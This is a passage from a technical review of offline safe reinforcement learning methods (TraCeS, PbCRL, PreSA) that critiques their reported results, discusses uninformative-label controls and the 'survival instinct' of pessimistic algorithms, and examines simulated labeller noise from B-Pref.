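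The reverse doesn't hold, so the condition is stricter than the 90% target. Suppose nine episodes have a P_T of 1 and the tenth has 0.1. The average P_T is 0.91, which meets the target. But the tenth episode's total cost is 2.30, so the average cost is 0.23, more than twice the budget. If the estimator gave bad episodes a P_T of 0.001, only about 1.5% of episodes could be bad within the budget.

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 tasks with a cost limit of 25, without giving it the limit or the cost function. Its average cost ranged from 11.3 to 24.7, so it met the limit on every task. PPO-Lag exceeded the limit on five tasks, even though it was given the true costs. A simpler baseline, which estimates a cost function and a limit from the same kind of labels, exceeded the limit on seven.

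TraCeS usually earned less reward than PPO-Lag, by 13% on Ant and 21% on HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah its cost was also higher, at 22.4 compared with 2.1, so its lower reward there did not come with greater safety. Low and colleagues report the average cost but not the share of acceptable episodes, so the results don't show whether the policies met the 90% target.

With 1,000 labelled trajectories per run, lowering the target from 90% to 50% raised the cost on Hopper from 18.0 to 49.1 and on CarRun from 21.4 to 41.0.

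The estimated costs peak around the step where the true total cost crosses the limit. This helps the policy stay within the limit but, as with the prefix labels, the peak may not be where the robot behaved worst.

TraCeS pretrains its estimator on DSRL's recordings, but its policies then train in the simulator for one to ten million steps. During this training, it collected labels for an average of 2,627 to 8,832 trajectories, depending on the task. The pretraining isn't essential, since TraCeS also stayed within the limit on all four tasks tested when it started from a random estimator. These results support learning a constraint from prefix labels, but they don't show that recordings alone are enough to learn a safe policy.

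### PbCRL: the right order but the wrong average

Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL) addresses a flaw in cost models like Safe RLHF's, which can evaluate a policy incorrectly even when they predict every label correctly.

Suppose a policy produces ten trajectories, nine with a cost of 10 and one with a cost of 200. The average is 29, so with κ = 25 the policy is unsafe. A cost model gives the nine trajectories a score of −1 and the tenth a score of +2. It ranks the tenth as the most costly and labels it unsafe, and it labels the other nine safe, all correctly. But its average score is

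(9 · (−1) + 2) / 10 = −0.7

This value is below the model's threshold of 0, so the policy counts as safe. The safety labels leave out the size of the cost, and the comparisons don't supply it because they determine only which trajectory has the higher cost.

Li and colleagues argue that Bradley-Terry models tend to produce roughly symmetric scores, while true costs often include a few very large values. Their remedy is a "dead zone" of width δ above the threshold. The probability that a trajectory is unsafe becomes

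P(τ is unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Ĉ(τ) − δ]))

With δ = 1, the probability for the tenth trajectory falls from 0.88 to 0.73. The upward push on its score during training is one minus this probability, so it rises from 0.12 to 0.27. Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, this loss gives unsafe trajectories higher estimated costs than the original loss does.

However, a dead zone can't recover the missing information. In the example, the tenth score would have to exceed 9 before the policy counted as unsafe. If a dead zone of width δ simply raised that score by δ, δ would have to be more than 7. But if the tenth trajectory had a cost of 30 instead of 200, all the labels would be the same and the true average would be 12, so a dead zone wide enough to reject the dangerous policy would also reject a safe one. Choosing the width therefore means assuming how bad violations usually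 are.

PbCRL adjusts δ during policy training by comparing the share of trajectories that the model classifies as unsafe with the share labeled unsafe. In the example both shares are 10%, so δ would not change. Li and colleagues found that a starting value of δ = 1 reproduced the true cost distribution best and that δ = 2 made policies too cautious. Someone with only labels could not compare cost distributions this way, because they would not have the true costs.

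They tested PbCRL on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The table shows return / cost on the three navigation tasks, including results for PPO-BT, their version of Safe RLHF with PPO.

| Task and limit | PPO-Lag, true costs | PbCRL | PPO-BT | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.50 / 20.70 | 23.41 / 18.50 | 24.26 / 26.97 | 5.78 / 8.20 |
| Push, 35 | 4.77 / 36.17 | 3.20 / 34.86 | 4.09 / 41.85 | 1.07 / 20.05 |
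| Button, 40 | 8.96 / 38.25 | 8.73 / 37.51 | 9.01 / 50.78 | −2.01 / 4.26 |

PbCRL stayed within the limit on all six tasks, while PPO-BT exceeded it on five. PbCRL's reward was lower than PPO-BT's on every task. On most tasks this was because PbCRL stayed within the limit, but on Walker2d PPO-BT also stayed within it and had a reward of 2,807, compared with 2,659 for PbCRL.

PbCRL's improvement comes partly from the dead zone and partly from a term that rewards variation among the estimated costs, which gives the policy a clearer signal. Without this term, PbCRL's return on Goal fell from 23.4 to 20.7 at almost the same cost.

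PbCRL also relies on new labels during training. When Li and colleagues trained the cost model only on labels collected beforehand, the policy's cost was 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push, slightly over both limits. The policy still learned in the simulator.

### PreSA: one policy for both kinds of label

PreSA uses neither a simulator nor models of reward and cost during training. It builds on an idea from CPL, the method of Hejna and colleagues, that a policy can act as its own scoring rule. If an optimal policy π* is penalised for departing from a reference policy π_ref, its advantage can be written as

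A*(s, a) = α · ln[π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

where α sets the strength of the penalty. An action thus has a high advantage if the optimal policy takes it more often than the reference does. PreSA gets its reference policy by behaviour cloning on all the segments. It then replaces π* with the policy being trained, π, and scores each segment by the sum

S(σ) = α · Σ ln[π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)]

The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability of a preference. The preference loss is the average of −ln P(σ⁺ ≻ σ⁻), where σ⁺ is the preferred segment.

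For safety, PreSA uses nearly the same sum with a different constant, β:

ψ(σ) = β · Σ ln[π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)]

It compares this with z, the average of ψ over the recorded segments. If y is +1 for a safe segment and −1 for an unsafe one, the probability of the correct label is

p(y|σ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−y · [ψ(σ) − z]))

Gong and colleagues adapted this part from language-model training based on prospect theory, which describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

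The two parts form a single problem: minimise the preference loss, subject to an average p of at least δ. (This δ is a required probability, unrelated to PbCRL's dead zone.) A multiplier ν combines them:

L = preference loss + ν · (δ − average p)

Training changes the policy to lower L and adjusts ν according to the constraint. If δ is 0.95 and the average p is 0.80, the gap is 0.15, so ν rises by 0.00075 per update with the step size of 0.005 used for Bullet-Safety-Gym. Once the average exceeds 0.95, ν falls and the preferences gain influence.

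In practice, Gong and colleagues compute the log-probability of an action as minus the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. A segment's score therefore measures how much closer the policy is to the recorded actions than the reference policy is. If β = 1, z = 0, and the policy's squared distance is 0.05 smaller than the reference policy's at each of 64 steps, then ψ = 3.2 and the probability of a correct "safe" label is 0.96. The policy satisfies the constraint by imitating safe segments more closely than the reference policy does and unsafe segments less closely.

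An unsafe label doesn't show which way the policy should change its action. If a car drove into a hazard with a steering value of 0.2, a policy that steers at −0.4 and one that steers at 0.8 are equally far from the recorded action, so PreSA gives both the same score for that step. One of them may still steer the car deeper into the hazard. The policy has to learn the right direction from the other segments and the preferences.

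The two kinds of label can also contradict each other. For example, a fast, unsafe segment may be preferred to a slow, safe one. With α = β = 1 and z = 0, scoring the fast segment +1 and the slow one −1 gives the preference a probability of 0.88, but each safety label only 0.27. Reversing the scores gives each safety label 0.73 and the preference 0.12. No policy can fit both kinds of label for this pair, so ν determines the trade-off between them. Safe RLHF can fit both because it has separate models for reward and cost, and it makes the trade-off in the final stage.

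Gong and colleagues define a feasible policy as one that reaches δ on every segment, but their training objective also weakens this constraint by requiring δ only on average. The class weights weaken it further. On Bullet-Safety-Gym, the safe segments together have a tenth of the weight of the unsafe ones, so a policy that classified every unsafe segment with certainty could reach a weighted average of 0.95 while averaging only 0.45 on the safe segments. The constraint would therefore allow a policy that avoids unsafe behaviour without learning much from safe behaviour.

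On Safety-Gymnasium, δ is 0.9 and safe segments have twice the weight of unsafe ones. A probability of 1 on the safe segments and an average of 0.70 on the unsafe ones would therefore be enough to reach δ. This may be one reason PreSA's policies are less safe on that suite.

PreSA raises the multiplier ν only when the policy misclassifies recorded segments. Unlike PPO-Lag's penalty, ν does not depend on the trained policy's cost, so a policy that classifies the segments well can be very unsafe when it runs and still not raise ν.

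### Featured tasks and all tasks

Gong and colleagues' main results table covers 17 of the 38 tasks, and an appendix covers the rest. PreSA's average cost is lower on the featured tasks in all three suites. The figures are normalized reward / normalized cost.

| Suite | Featured tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.22 / 0.78 (10 tasks) | 0.25 / 1.23 (21 tasks) |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.28 / 0.29 (4) | 0.41 / 0.81 (8) |
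| MetaDrive | 0.27 / 0.44 (3) | 0.32 / 0.51 (9) |

The published average of 0.78 appears to be an error, because the ten costs listed above it average 0.89. Both figures are under the limit, but the average over all 21 tasks is not.

The main table does not include PreSA's three worst results on Safety-Gymnasium: 5.89 on HopperVelocity, 4.11 on HalfCheetahVelocity and 2.86 on CarCircle1. Without those two velocity tasks, the average over the remaining 19 would be 0.83, so the suite's high average doesn't mean PreSA is unsafe on most tasks.

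But the quality of the safety labels doesn't easily explain PreSA's failures on those two tasks. BC-Safe-Seg, which imitates the segments labelled safe, had costs of 0.64 on HopperVelocity and 0.54 on HalfCheetahVelocity. Its rewards were also higher than PreSA's, at 0.64 compared with 0.42 on HopperVelocity and 0.92 compared with 0.71 on HalfCheetahVelocity.

The selection affects the baselines too. BC-Safe is safe on eight of MetaDrive's nine roads, but the three featured in the main table include the one where it fails. Its average cost is 1.20 on those three roads and 0.58 on all nine, so a reader of the main table alone would conclude that it is unsafe on MetaDrive.

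### What "matches or surpasses" supports

Gong and colleagues conclude that PreSA "matches or surpasses" offline methods that have access to the true rewards and costs. They compare it with BC-All, BC-Safe and CDT. Of these, only CDT learns from both rewards and costs, and BC-All uses neither.

The suite averages for all three are identical to those published in 2023, so Gong and colleagues probably reused the old results. Their results therefore don't show how PreSA compares with newer methods such as BCRL, which is safe on all 38 tasks.

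The next table gives the averages over all tasks. Binary Alignment, another baseline from Gong and colleagues, labels a segment positive only if it is both safe and preferred.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive | Safe tasks, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSA | 0.25 / 1.23 | 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.51 | 31 |
| Safe RLHF with CDT | 0.32 / 1.70 | 0.59 / 1.49 | 0.37 / 1.25 | 12 |
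| BC-Safe-Seg | 0.38 / 1.34 | 0.53 / 2.11 | 0.10 / 0.17 | 21 |
| Binary Alignment | 0.03 / 1.22 | 0.23 / 1.27 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 28 |
| BC-Safe (true costs) | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 |
| CDT (true rewards and costs) | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |

PreSA is safe on the most tasks of any method trained on labels and on as many as BC-Safe, which is an achievement for a method that never receives a cost. But the number of safe tasks is a poor measure of success on its own, because Binary Alignment is safe on 28 tasks while earning almost no reward on two of the three suites.

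Applying DSRL's safety-first rule to each task gives a more mixed result for PreSA:

| PreSA compared with | PreSA better | Other method better | Equal reward | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 19 tasks | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| CDT | 16 | 18 | 0 | 4 |

Eight of PreSA's 19 wins over BC-Safe are on MetaDrive, where it earns considerably more reward at a similar average cost. On the other two suites, BC-Safe wins 13 tasks and PreSA wins 11. One of those 11 is PointButton2, where PreSA is safe but earns a reward of −0.10, less than the worst recorded trajectory.

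PreSA and CDT are both safe on 18 tasks, and CDT gets a higher reward on 15 of them. In 13 of PreSA's 16 wins, CDT breaks the safety limit. In four of those 13, CDT exceeds the limit by 12% or less, so a rerun could easily bring it back under.

The phrase is therefore defensible for the number of safe tasks, but not for reward. Gong and colleagues also say that PreSA has much less information than the methods with true data. This is true compared with CDT, but not necessarily with BC-Safe. BallCircle has 886 trajectories, so BC-Safe needs 886 safety labels for each threshold, whereas PreSA gets 20,000 safety labels and 10,000 preferences.

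### What PreSA gives up for safety

On Bullet-Safety-Gym, PreSA and BC-Safe have almost the same average cost, 0.81 and 0.82, but PreSA earns a lower average reward, 0.41 compared with 0.52. The difference in reward is largest on the circle tasks. On CarCircle, PreSA earns 0.08, BC-Safe 0.50 and CDT 0.75, and all three stay within the cost limit. On BallCircle, PreSA earns 0.22 with a cost at 3% of the limit, while BC-Safe earns 0.52 with a cost at 65%.

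Some of this caution comes from the objective rather than the tasks. Its reference point z makes PreSA safer overall but sharply lowers reward on tasks that don't need it. When Gong and colleagues removed z, reward rose from 0.08 to 0.46 on CarCircle and from 0.22 to 0.39 on BallCircle, and both policies stayed safe. But four other policies became unsafe, and the suite's average cost rose from 0.81 to 1.93.

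PreSA's safety also depends on a narrow choice of settings. Gong and colleagues tested 13 alternatives on Bullet-Safety-Gym, each changing only α, β, δ or the balance between the classes. The average cost exceeded the limit in all 13, ranging from 1.19 to 2.83. The published settings were safe on seven of the eight tasks, while none of the alternatives was safe on more than five.

The PreSA paper describes the method as robust to α and β. This is true on CarRun, where the policy stayed safe at every setting tested, but on DroneRun halving β raised the cost from 0.33 to 2.49. The paper lists settings for Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym but not for MetaDrive, the suite where PreSA has its clearest advantage over BC-Safe.

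## Testing whether the labels made any difference

PreSA learned safe policies on 31 of DSRL's 38 tasks, but this alone doesn't show that the labels made them safe. The recordings may contain enough good behaviour for the same algorithm to do as well with useless labels. Training it on useless labels and comparing the results would test this.

### Replacing every reward with a constant

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) tested whether reward labels made a difference in 17 datasets from D4RL. They replaced every recorded reward with zero or with the dataset's average reward, trained four common offline algorithms on the altered data, and scored the policies with the true rewards.

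The table shows some results for one of the four, advantage-weighted regression (AWR). "Medium" and "expert" describe the quality of the recorded behaviour.

| Dataset | True rewards | Average reward | Zero reward | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 |
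| Maze2D, medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| Merging traffic | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 |

On the hopping robot, training on the average reward worked slightly better than training on the true rewards, so a good score on that task isn't evidence of a good reward function. In the maze, both constant rewards did worse than random actions. The maze recordings show a ball travelling to randomly chosen places, and only the reward identifies which place is the goal.

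AWR imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to more reward than expected. If every reward is zero, all the weights are equal and AWR becomes behaviour cloning. A positive constant reward can still guide learning when episodes differ in length. With a reward of 1 per step, a hopper that falls after 100 steps earns 100 and one that stays up for 1,000 steps earns 1,000, so AWR favours staying upright. This may be why setting every reward to the average worked better than setting it to zero on all five hopper datasets.

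To choose tasks, Shin and colleagues calculated a loss for each dataset by dividing the gap between the true-reward score and the best of three alternatives (average reward, zero reward and random actions) by the gap between the true-reward score and the worst. For the medium maze this gives 89.8 / 104.1, a loss of 86%. They kept the five datasets with a loss of about 20% or more: two mazes, merging traffic, a kitchen robot and HalfCheetah with random recorded behaviour. The other twelve had losses of at most 17%, and six of those had no loss.

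This percentage depends heavily on the formula. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), an earlier version of the work with the same AWR scores, divided by the true-reward score instead. This made the loss for HalfCheetah with random behaviour 539%, compared with 20% in the later version, because the true-reward score for that task was only 11.0.

The loss also depends on the algorithm. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, AWR lost 5%, but CQL, a more pessimistic algorithm, fell from 5602.9 with the true rewards to 1145.4 with the average reward. A loss of zero can also mean that the algorithm failed even with the true rewards. BEAR scored 18.6 with them in the medium maze, which is worse than random actions.

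Shin and colleagues also trained policies on synthetic preferences. On a scale where random actions score 0 and true rewards score 100, their best preference-based policy on the medium hopper data scored 93.6, but the average-reward baseline scored 103.6, so the high score gives no reason to think the preferences helped. They clearly helped in the medium maze, where 15 comparisons were enough for a score of 86.4 and the average-reward baseline scored −16.

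Newer work still uses some of these datasets. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) tests preference learning on D4RL's walking and kitchen tasks, but it also measures the correlation between the learned rewards and the true ones. This correlation is a direct check on the learned rewards, even on a task where the policy's performance hardly depends on them.

Uninformative labels may be enough for an easy version of a problem but not for a harder one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) trained cars to brake for pedestrians who may be hidden from view. Giving unlabelled steps a constant minimum reward worked well enough in the simpler scenes, but the harder ones needed more informative rewards.

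### The survival instinct

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained five algorithms on rewards that were zero, random or negated. Negating the rewards gives the worst behaviour the highest reward. The next table gives normalized scores for ATAC, one of the more pessimistic algorithms.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Behaviour cloning | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
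|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium hopper data, policies trained with each of the three wrong rewards outperformed those trained with the true ones. They were also safer, in the sense that the hopper stayed up longer. With negated rewards, it stayed up for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 808 with true rewards and 457 in the recordings.

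The explanation starts with the pessimism of many offline algorithms, which assign a low value to anything the data don't cover because their estimates there are guesses. Suppose the negated rewards lie between −1 and 0 and the discount factor is 0.99. The worst discounted total the hopper can get among recorded states is −1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100. If the algorithm values unrecorded states at −200, it rates leaving the data immediately as worse than continuing the worst recorded behaviour forever. Li, Misra and colleagues call the resulting tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

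Whether this produces good behaviour depends on what the data cover. Hopper episodes stop at a fall, and Li, Misra and colleagues removed the final step of each fall before training on wrong rewards. The hopper therefore has to stay upright to remain among recorded states for long. In the medium data, longer episodes also have higher scores, so surviving longer is nearly the same as scoring well. Behaviour cloning, by contrast, copies recorded actions regardless of where they lead, including those that came just before a fall.

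HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so a robot can run badly for a whole episode without leaving the states covered by the data. With wrong rewards, ATAC did worse than behaviour cloning on the medium-expert data. The medium-replay hopper data come from many different policies, so the robot has more ways to survive without performing well.

Formally, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the wrong reward subject to never leaving the data. This is a constrained problem like DSRL's, but the "cost" is 1 for every unrecorded state-action pair and the threshold is 0. The main theorem requires that:

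- the wrong rewards lie between −1 and 1;
- at least one policy can stay within the data indefinitely;
- any policy that nearly maximises the wrong reward while staying within the data is also nearly optimal for the true reward;
- a tiny chance of leaving the data doesn't permit a sudden jump in the wrong reward, and the data cover the best policy that stays inside;
- the algorithm is pessimistic enough, and the dataset is large.

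The learned policy is then very likely to be nearly optimal and to leave the data only rarely. This result depends mostly on the third condition, which the paper calls positive data bias, and nobody can verify that condition without knowing the true reward. The safety guarantee only limits how often the policy leaves the data, so it rules out hazards only if every recorded state is safe.

The experiments should also be discounted slightly. Li, Misra and colleagues chose among up to four settings for each dataset and each wrong reward by running policies in the simulator and comparing their true scores, so some information about the true reward reached the final policies. This can't explain all the results, because the Decision Transformer, a sequence model they didn't tune, scored about 63 on the medium hopper data with every wrong reward and 62.4 with the true one. CDT builds on this model,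 so Safe RLHF with CDT needs the same check.

To measure data bias, Li, Misra and colleagues propose dividing the best achievable score by the gap between that score and the worst score under the three wrong rewards. The higher this ratio, the less we can infer about the reward from a good policy. If the best score is 100, the ratio is about 12 (100 / 8.5) for the medium hopper data and about 1.7 (100 / 59) for the HalfCheetah medium-expert data.

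### Can DSRL's data make a policy safe on their own?

Li, Misra and colleagues tested safety on DSRL's 16 Safety-Gymnasium navigation datasets. They deleted every step with a cost and ran two unmodified algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, on the rest. Because they kept the true rewards and used the recorded costs to decide which steps to delete, the experiment tested the effect of training on safe data and did not test useless labels.

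ATAC stayed within the limit on nine tasks and PSPI on six. The comparison used the best published result on each task from the DSRL baselines other than behaviour cloning, and those results were safe on seven tasks. BC-Safe, which was left out of that comparison, is safe on 13.

| Task | ATAC reward / cost | PSPI reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| PointPush1 | 0.18 / 0.51 | 0.20 / 0.85 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.50 / 0.99 | 0.41 / 0.78 |
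| PointGoal2 | 0.55 / 2.30 | 0.45 / 2.55 |
| CarCircle2 | 0.64 / 5.96 | 0.64 / 5.99 |

These costs are divided by a limit of 34.29, which gives the same result as averaging over DSRL's three thresholds. ATAC's car therefore spent about 34 steps per episode in hazards on CarGoal1 and violated the constraint on about 204 of 500 steps on CarCircle2, even though its training data contained no violations. Imitating the whole uncleaned dataset gives a third of that cost on CarGoal1. The theory predicts almost no violations when all the data are safe, but Li, Misra and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't account for the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data.

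The full DSRL datasets are better suited to testing safety labels than the hopper data are to testing rewards, except on the seven tasks where BC-All is already safe. Most DSRL trajectories come from safety-trained policies, but that doesn't necessarily give the datasets a positive bias. The cost threshold was deliberately varied, so a policy can stay within the data and still violate the constraint constantly, as BC-All's high costs show.

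Imitation alone can produce a safe policy when nearly all the recorded behaviour is safe, the recordings cover the states the cloned policy drifts into, and the safety threshold allows a few mistakes. It can't when the data mixes careful and reckless trajectories and the learner has no signal for which to copy. Even violation-free data may not be enough. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* reports safety improvements of over 400% on safe-only datasets with a method that identifies dangerous states. The method outperformed baselines that included behaviour cloning.

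Gong and colleagues provide some useful comparisons for PreSA. The figures are normalized reward / normalized cost.

| Task | BC-All | Imitation of safe segments | PreSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2dVelocity | 0.79 / 3.88 | 0.78 / 0.01 | 0.79 / 0.00 |
| DroneRun | 0.24 / 2.13 | 0.17 / 5.97 | 0.16 / 0.33 |
| MetaDrive mediummean | 0.77 / 2.53 | 0.09 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.43 |

On Walker2dVelocity, the safety labels clearly matter, but using them to filter the segments works as well as PreSA. On DroneRun, filtering makes things worse while PreSA is safe, so something else in PreSA's training must help. On the MetaDrive road, filtering and PreSA are both safe, but PreSA earns much more reward, perhaps because of the preferences.

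Gong and colleagues also trained the two parts of PreSA separately on Bullet-Safety-Gym. Training on preferences alone led to relatively high rewards, and training on safety labels alone produced safe policies on most tasks. This is good evidence that the safety labels contribute, although removing part of the training objective is a different test from keeping it and using useless labels.

### Controls in recent work

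No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained an offline safe learner on completely uninformative safety labels, but a few studies have run related checks.

*Certified Safety Curation* tested whether labels work less well than exact costs. It trained a filter on 200 trajectories, once with labels marking which were over budget and once with their numeric costs, and then trained a policy to imitate the trajectories each filter selected. On HalfCheetah, where the budget was 20, 19% of the trajectories selected using labels were unsafe, and the resulting policy had a cost of 6.6. With numeric costs, 24% were unsafe and the policy's cost was 31.0. The paper attributes the success of so few labels to the tasks, in which a few simple features of the state separate safe from unsafe behaviour. Each label also applies to all 1,000 states of its trajectory, which gives about 200,000 labelled states.

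*OSIL* (2026), which learns from trajectories marked as undesirable, compared its learned cost with the true cost and found that it recovered the true cost in most environments. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) flipped the labels of a random 20% of trajectories, but this leaves most of the information in the labels intact.

### A control protocol

A full test needs the following runs on the same segments, with the same seeds and thresholds.

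1. Correct labels.
2. Shuffled preferences. A coin toss decides the winner of each pair, and the safety labels stay correct.
3. Constant safety labels. Every segment gets +1, and the preferences stay correct.
4. Inverted safety labels. Safe becomes unsafe and the reverse. A separate run can invert the preferences.
5. Imitation of safe segments only.
6. An offline method with the true rewards and costs, such as BCRL, as the upper reference.

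If every method needs retraining for each threshold, this takes 54 training runs per task with three seeds and three thresholds. Four tasks would take 216 runs, fewer than the 342 that most algorithms need for one pass through DSRL.

Constant labels cause technical problems for PreSA. Its class weights depend on the ratio of safe to unsafe segments, which is undefined if there are no unsafe ones. PreSA also scores segments relative to their average, so they can't all score above it. At the start of training, the average probability of a correct label is 0.5. If it stays there with a target of 0.95, the multiplier rises by 0.45 × 0.005 = 0.00225 per update, and the impossible constraint gradually outweighs the preferences. Randomly shuffled safety labels would have much the same effect.

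Inverted labels are a fairer control for PreSA because they are just as easy to learn as the correct ones. Each segment should keep its original weight, so only the meaning of the labels changes.

The scores in this table are hypothetical and are written as normalized reward / normalized cost. They show three patterns that could all begin with the same good result.

| Training | Both kinds of label matter | Filtering by safety is enough | The labels don't matter |
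|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.50 / 0.7 | 0.50 / 0.7 | 0.50 / 0.7 |
| Shuffled preferences | 0.25 / 0.6 | 0.49 / 0.7 | 0.49 / 0.7 |
| Constant safety labels | 0.65 / 2.8 | 0.52 / 2.6 | 0.50 / 0.8 |
| Inverted safety labels | 0.60 / 4.1 | 0.51 / 3.9 | 0.51 / 0.7 |
| Imitation of safe segments | 0.35 / 1.4 | 0.50 / 0.7 | 0.48 / 0.8 |
| True rewards and costs | 0.60 / 0.8 | 0.60 / 0.8 | 0.52 / 0.7 |
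| BC-All | 0.55 / 3.0 | 0.55 / 3.0 | 0.45 / 1.6 |

If both kinds of label matter, shuffling the preferences lowers reward and corrupting the safety labels raises cost. If filtering is enough, the safety labels are still necessary, but the preferences and the elaborate training add nothing. In the last column, even inverted labels produce a safe policy. BC-All is unsafe there, so the safety must come from something in the algorithm, as with the survival instinct on the hopper data.

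A control might also score 0.00 / 0.0 because training collapsed and the robot hardly moves. Counting only safe policies would then make useless labels look effective, just as it makes Binary Alignment look better than it is. The true-value run shouldn't be treated as a strict upper limit, because on the medium hopper data, ATAC did worse with true rewards than with any of the wrong ones.

Finally, the experimenter has to decide how to tune the controls. A control that keeps the settings chosen for the correct labels could fail merely because they don't suit it, and PreSA's results are very sensitive to its settings. But retuning each control in the simulator lets true scores influence a run that is supposed to have no information. The experimenter can report both versions, with the same number of trial policies for every run. If a control matches the run with correct labels only after retuning,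 the simulator has probably supplied some of the information the labels were meant to provide.

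## Simulated mistakes and comparison with human labels

A script that computes safety labels uses the same cost function that later scores the policy, so its labels are never wrong by the standard of the final test. It can also make distinctions that few people could see in a video. On a 1,000-step task with κ = 20, for example, PreSA's rule accepts a 64-step segment with one violating step and rejects a segment with two. A method that depends on such distinctions will do better in a synthetic experiment than it would with human labellers.

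To find out how much better, experimenters can damage the computed labels on purpose or collect human labels for comparison.

### B-Pref's simulated teachers

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, introduced simulated teachers that each depart from perfect labelling in one way. A teacher gives a segment of k steps the score

G(σ) = Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ rₜ

and prefers σ₁ to σ₂ with the Bradley-Terry probability, scaled by a constant β:

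P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[G(σ₁) − G(σ₂)]))

β sets how reliably the teacher picks the higher-scoring clip. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always picking that clip (a hard label). A γ below 1 makes the teacher short-sighted by giving the end of a clip more weight than the beginning.

| Teacher | Departure from perfect labels |
|---|---|
| Oracle | None |
| Stoc | Chooses at random with β = 1, so close pairs often get the wrong label |
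| Myopic | Uses γ = 0.9 |
| Skip | Discards a pair if both reward sums are below a threshold |
| Equal | Records a tie if the two sums differ by less than a threshold |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its labels, however clear the difference |

Suppose segment A earns 1 point in each of its first ten steps and nothing in the next ten, while segment B earns nothing in its first ten steps and 0.5 points in each of the next ten. The sums are 10 and 5, so the Oracle prefers A. With γ = 0.9, the scores are about 2.3 and 3.3, so the Myopic teacher prefers B.

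Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms that learn a reward function from preferences while acting in the simulator. They used two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both algorithms did fairly well when the labels were correct, including with ties and skipped pairs, but often did poorly with the Stoc and Mistake teachers. On the four-legged robot, ties or skipped pairs worked better than perfect labels, possibly because a hard label on a nearly equal pair pushes the two scores apart when they should stay close.

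*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still uses this method and applies all five distortions at once, which is probably closer to a real person but makes it harder to tell which distortion causes the harm. All of B-Pref's teachers judge a segment by the reward within it, so none imitates a person who judges by regret. They also don't give safety labels.

### Flipping PreSA's labels

Gong and colleagues tested PreSA with the simplest kind of error, reversing 10, 20 or 30% of the safety labels at random. The table shows PreSA's normalized cost. The last column, calculated from the published label counts, gives the share of "safe" labels that would be wrong at 30% noise and κ = 10.

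| Task | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% | Wrong "safe" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 1.49 | 63% |
| BallCircle | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 68% |
| DroneCircle | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 59% |
| DroneRun | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 24% |

The last column helps explain the others. BallRun has 4,045 safe segments and 15,955 unsafe ones at κ = 10. Reversing 30% of each leaves about 2,830 correct "safe" labels and adds about 4,790 false ones, so most of the segments PreSA learns to imitate are unsafe. On DroneRun, where most segments are safe, three quarters of the "safe" labels are still correct and the cost hardly changes. The problem is milder at higher thresholds (39% on BallRun at κ = 40), but the pattern across the four tasks is the same. DSRL's outlier filter, which makes unsafe trajectories look safe, contaminates the safe group in a similar way.

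Reward rose with the noise on the three tasks where cost rose, for example from 0.19 to 0.29 on BallRun. This is consistent with the tendency of unsafe segments to earn more reward on these tasks.

The label noise did more harm than a loss of information alone would have done. Reversing a share p of the labels multiplies the average difference between two groups by 1 − 2p, so a learner needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2p)² times as many labels to detect it. At 30% noise, that is about 6 times as many, so 10,000 noisy pairs carry about as much information as 1,600 clean ones. With 2,000 clean pairs, PreSA had a cost of only 0.14 on BallRun and 0.62 on DroneCircle. The calculation is crude, but the gap between 0.14 and 1.49 is large.

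With noisy preferences, by contrast, PreSA's cost stayed below 1 on all four tasks at every noise level, but its reward on DroneCircle fell from 0.54 to 0.35, 0.23 and 0.18 as the noise increased. On BallRun, reward stayed at about 0.20 throughout. These runs are a partial version of the shuffled-preference control, which would be equivalent to 50% noise. They suggest that PreSA needs its preferences on DroneCircle but gains little from them on BallRun.

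### When noise appears to help

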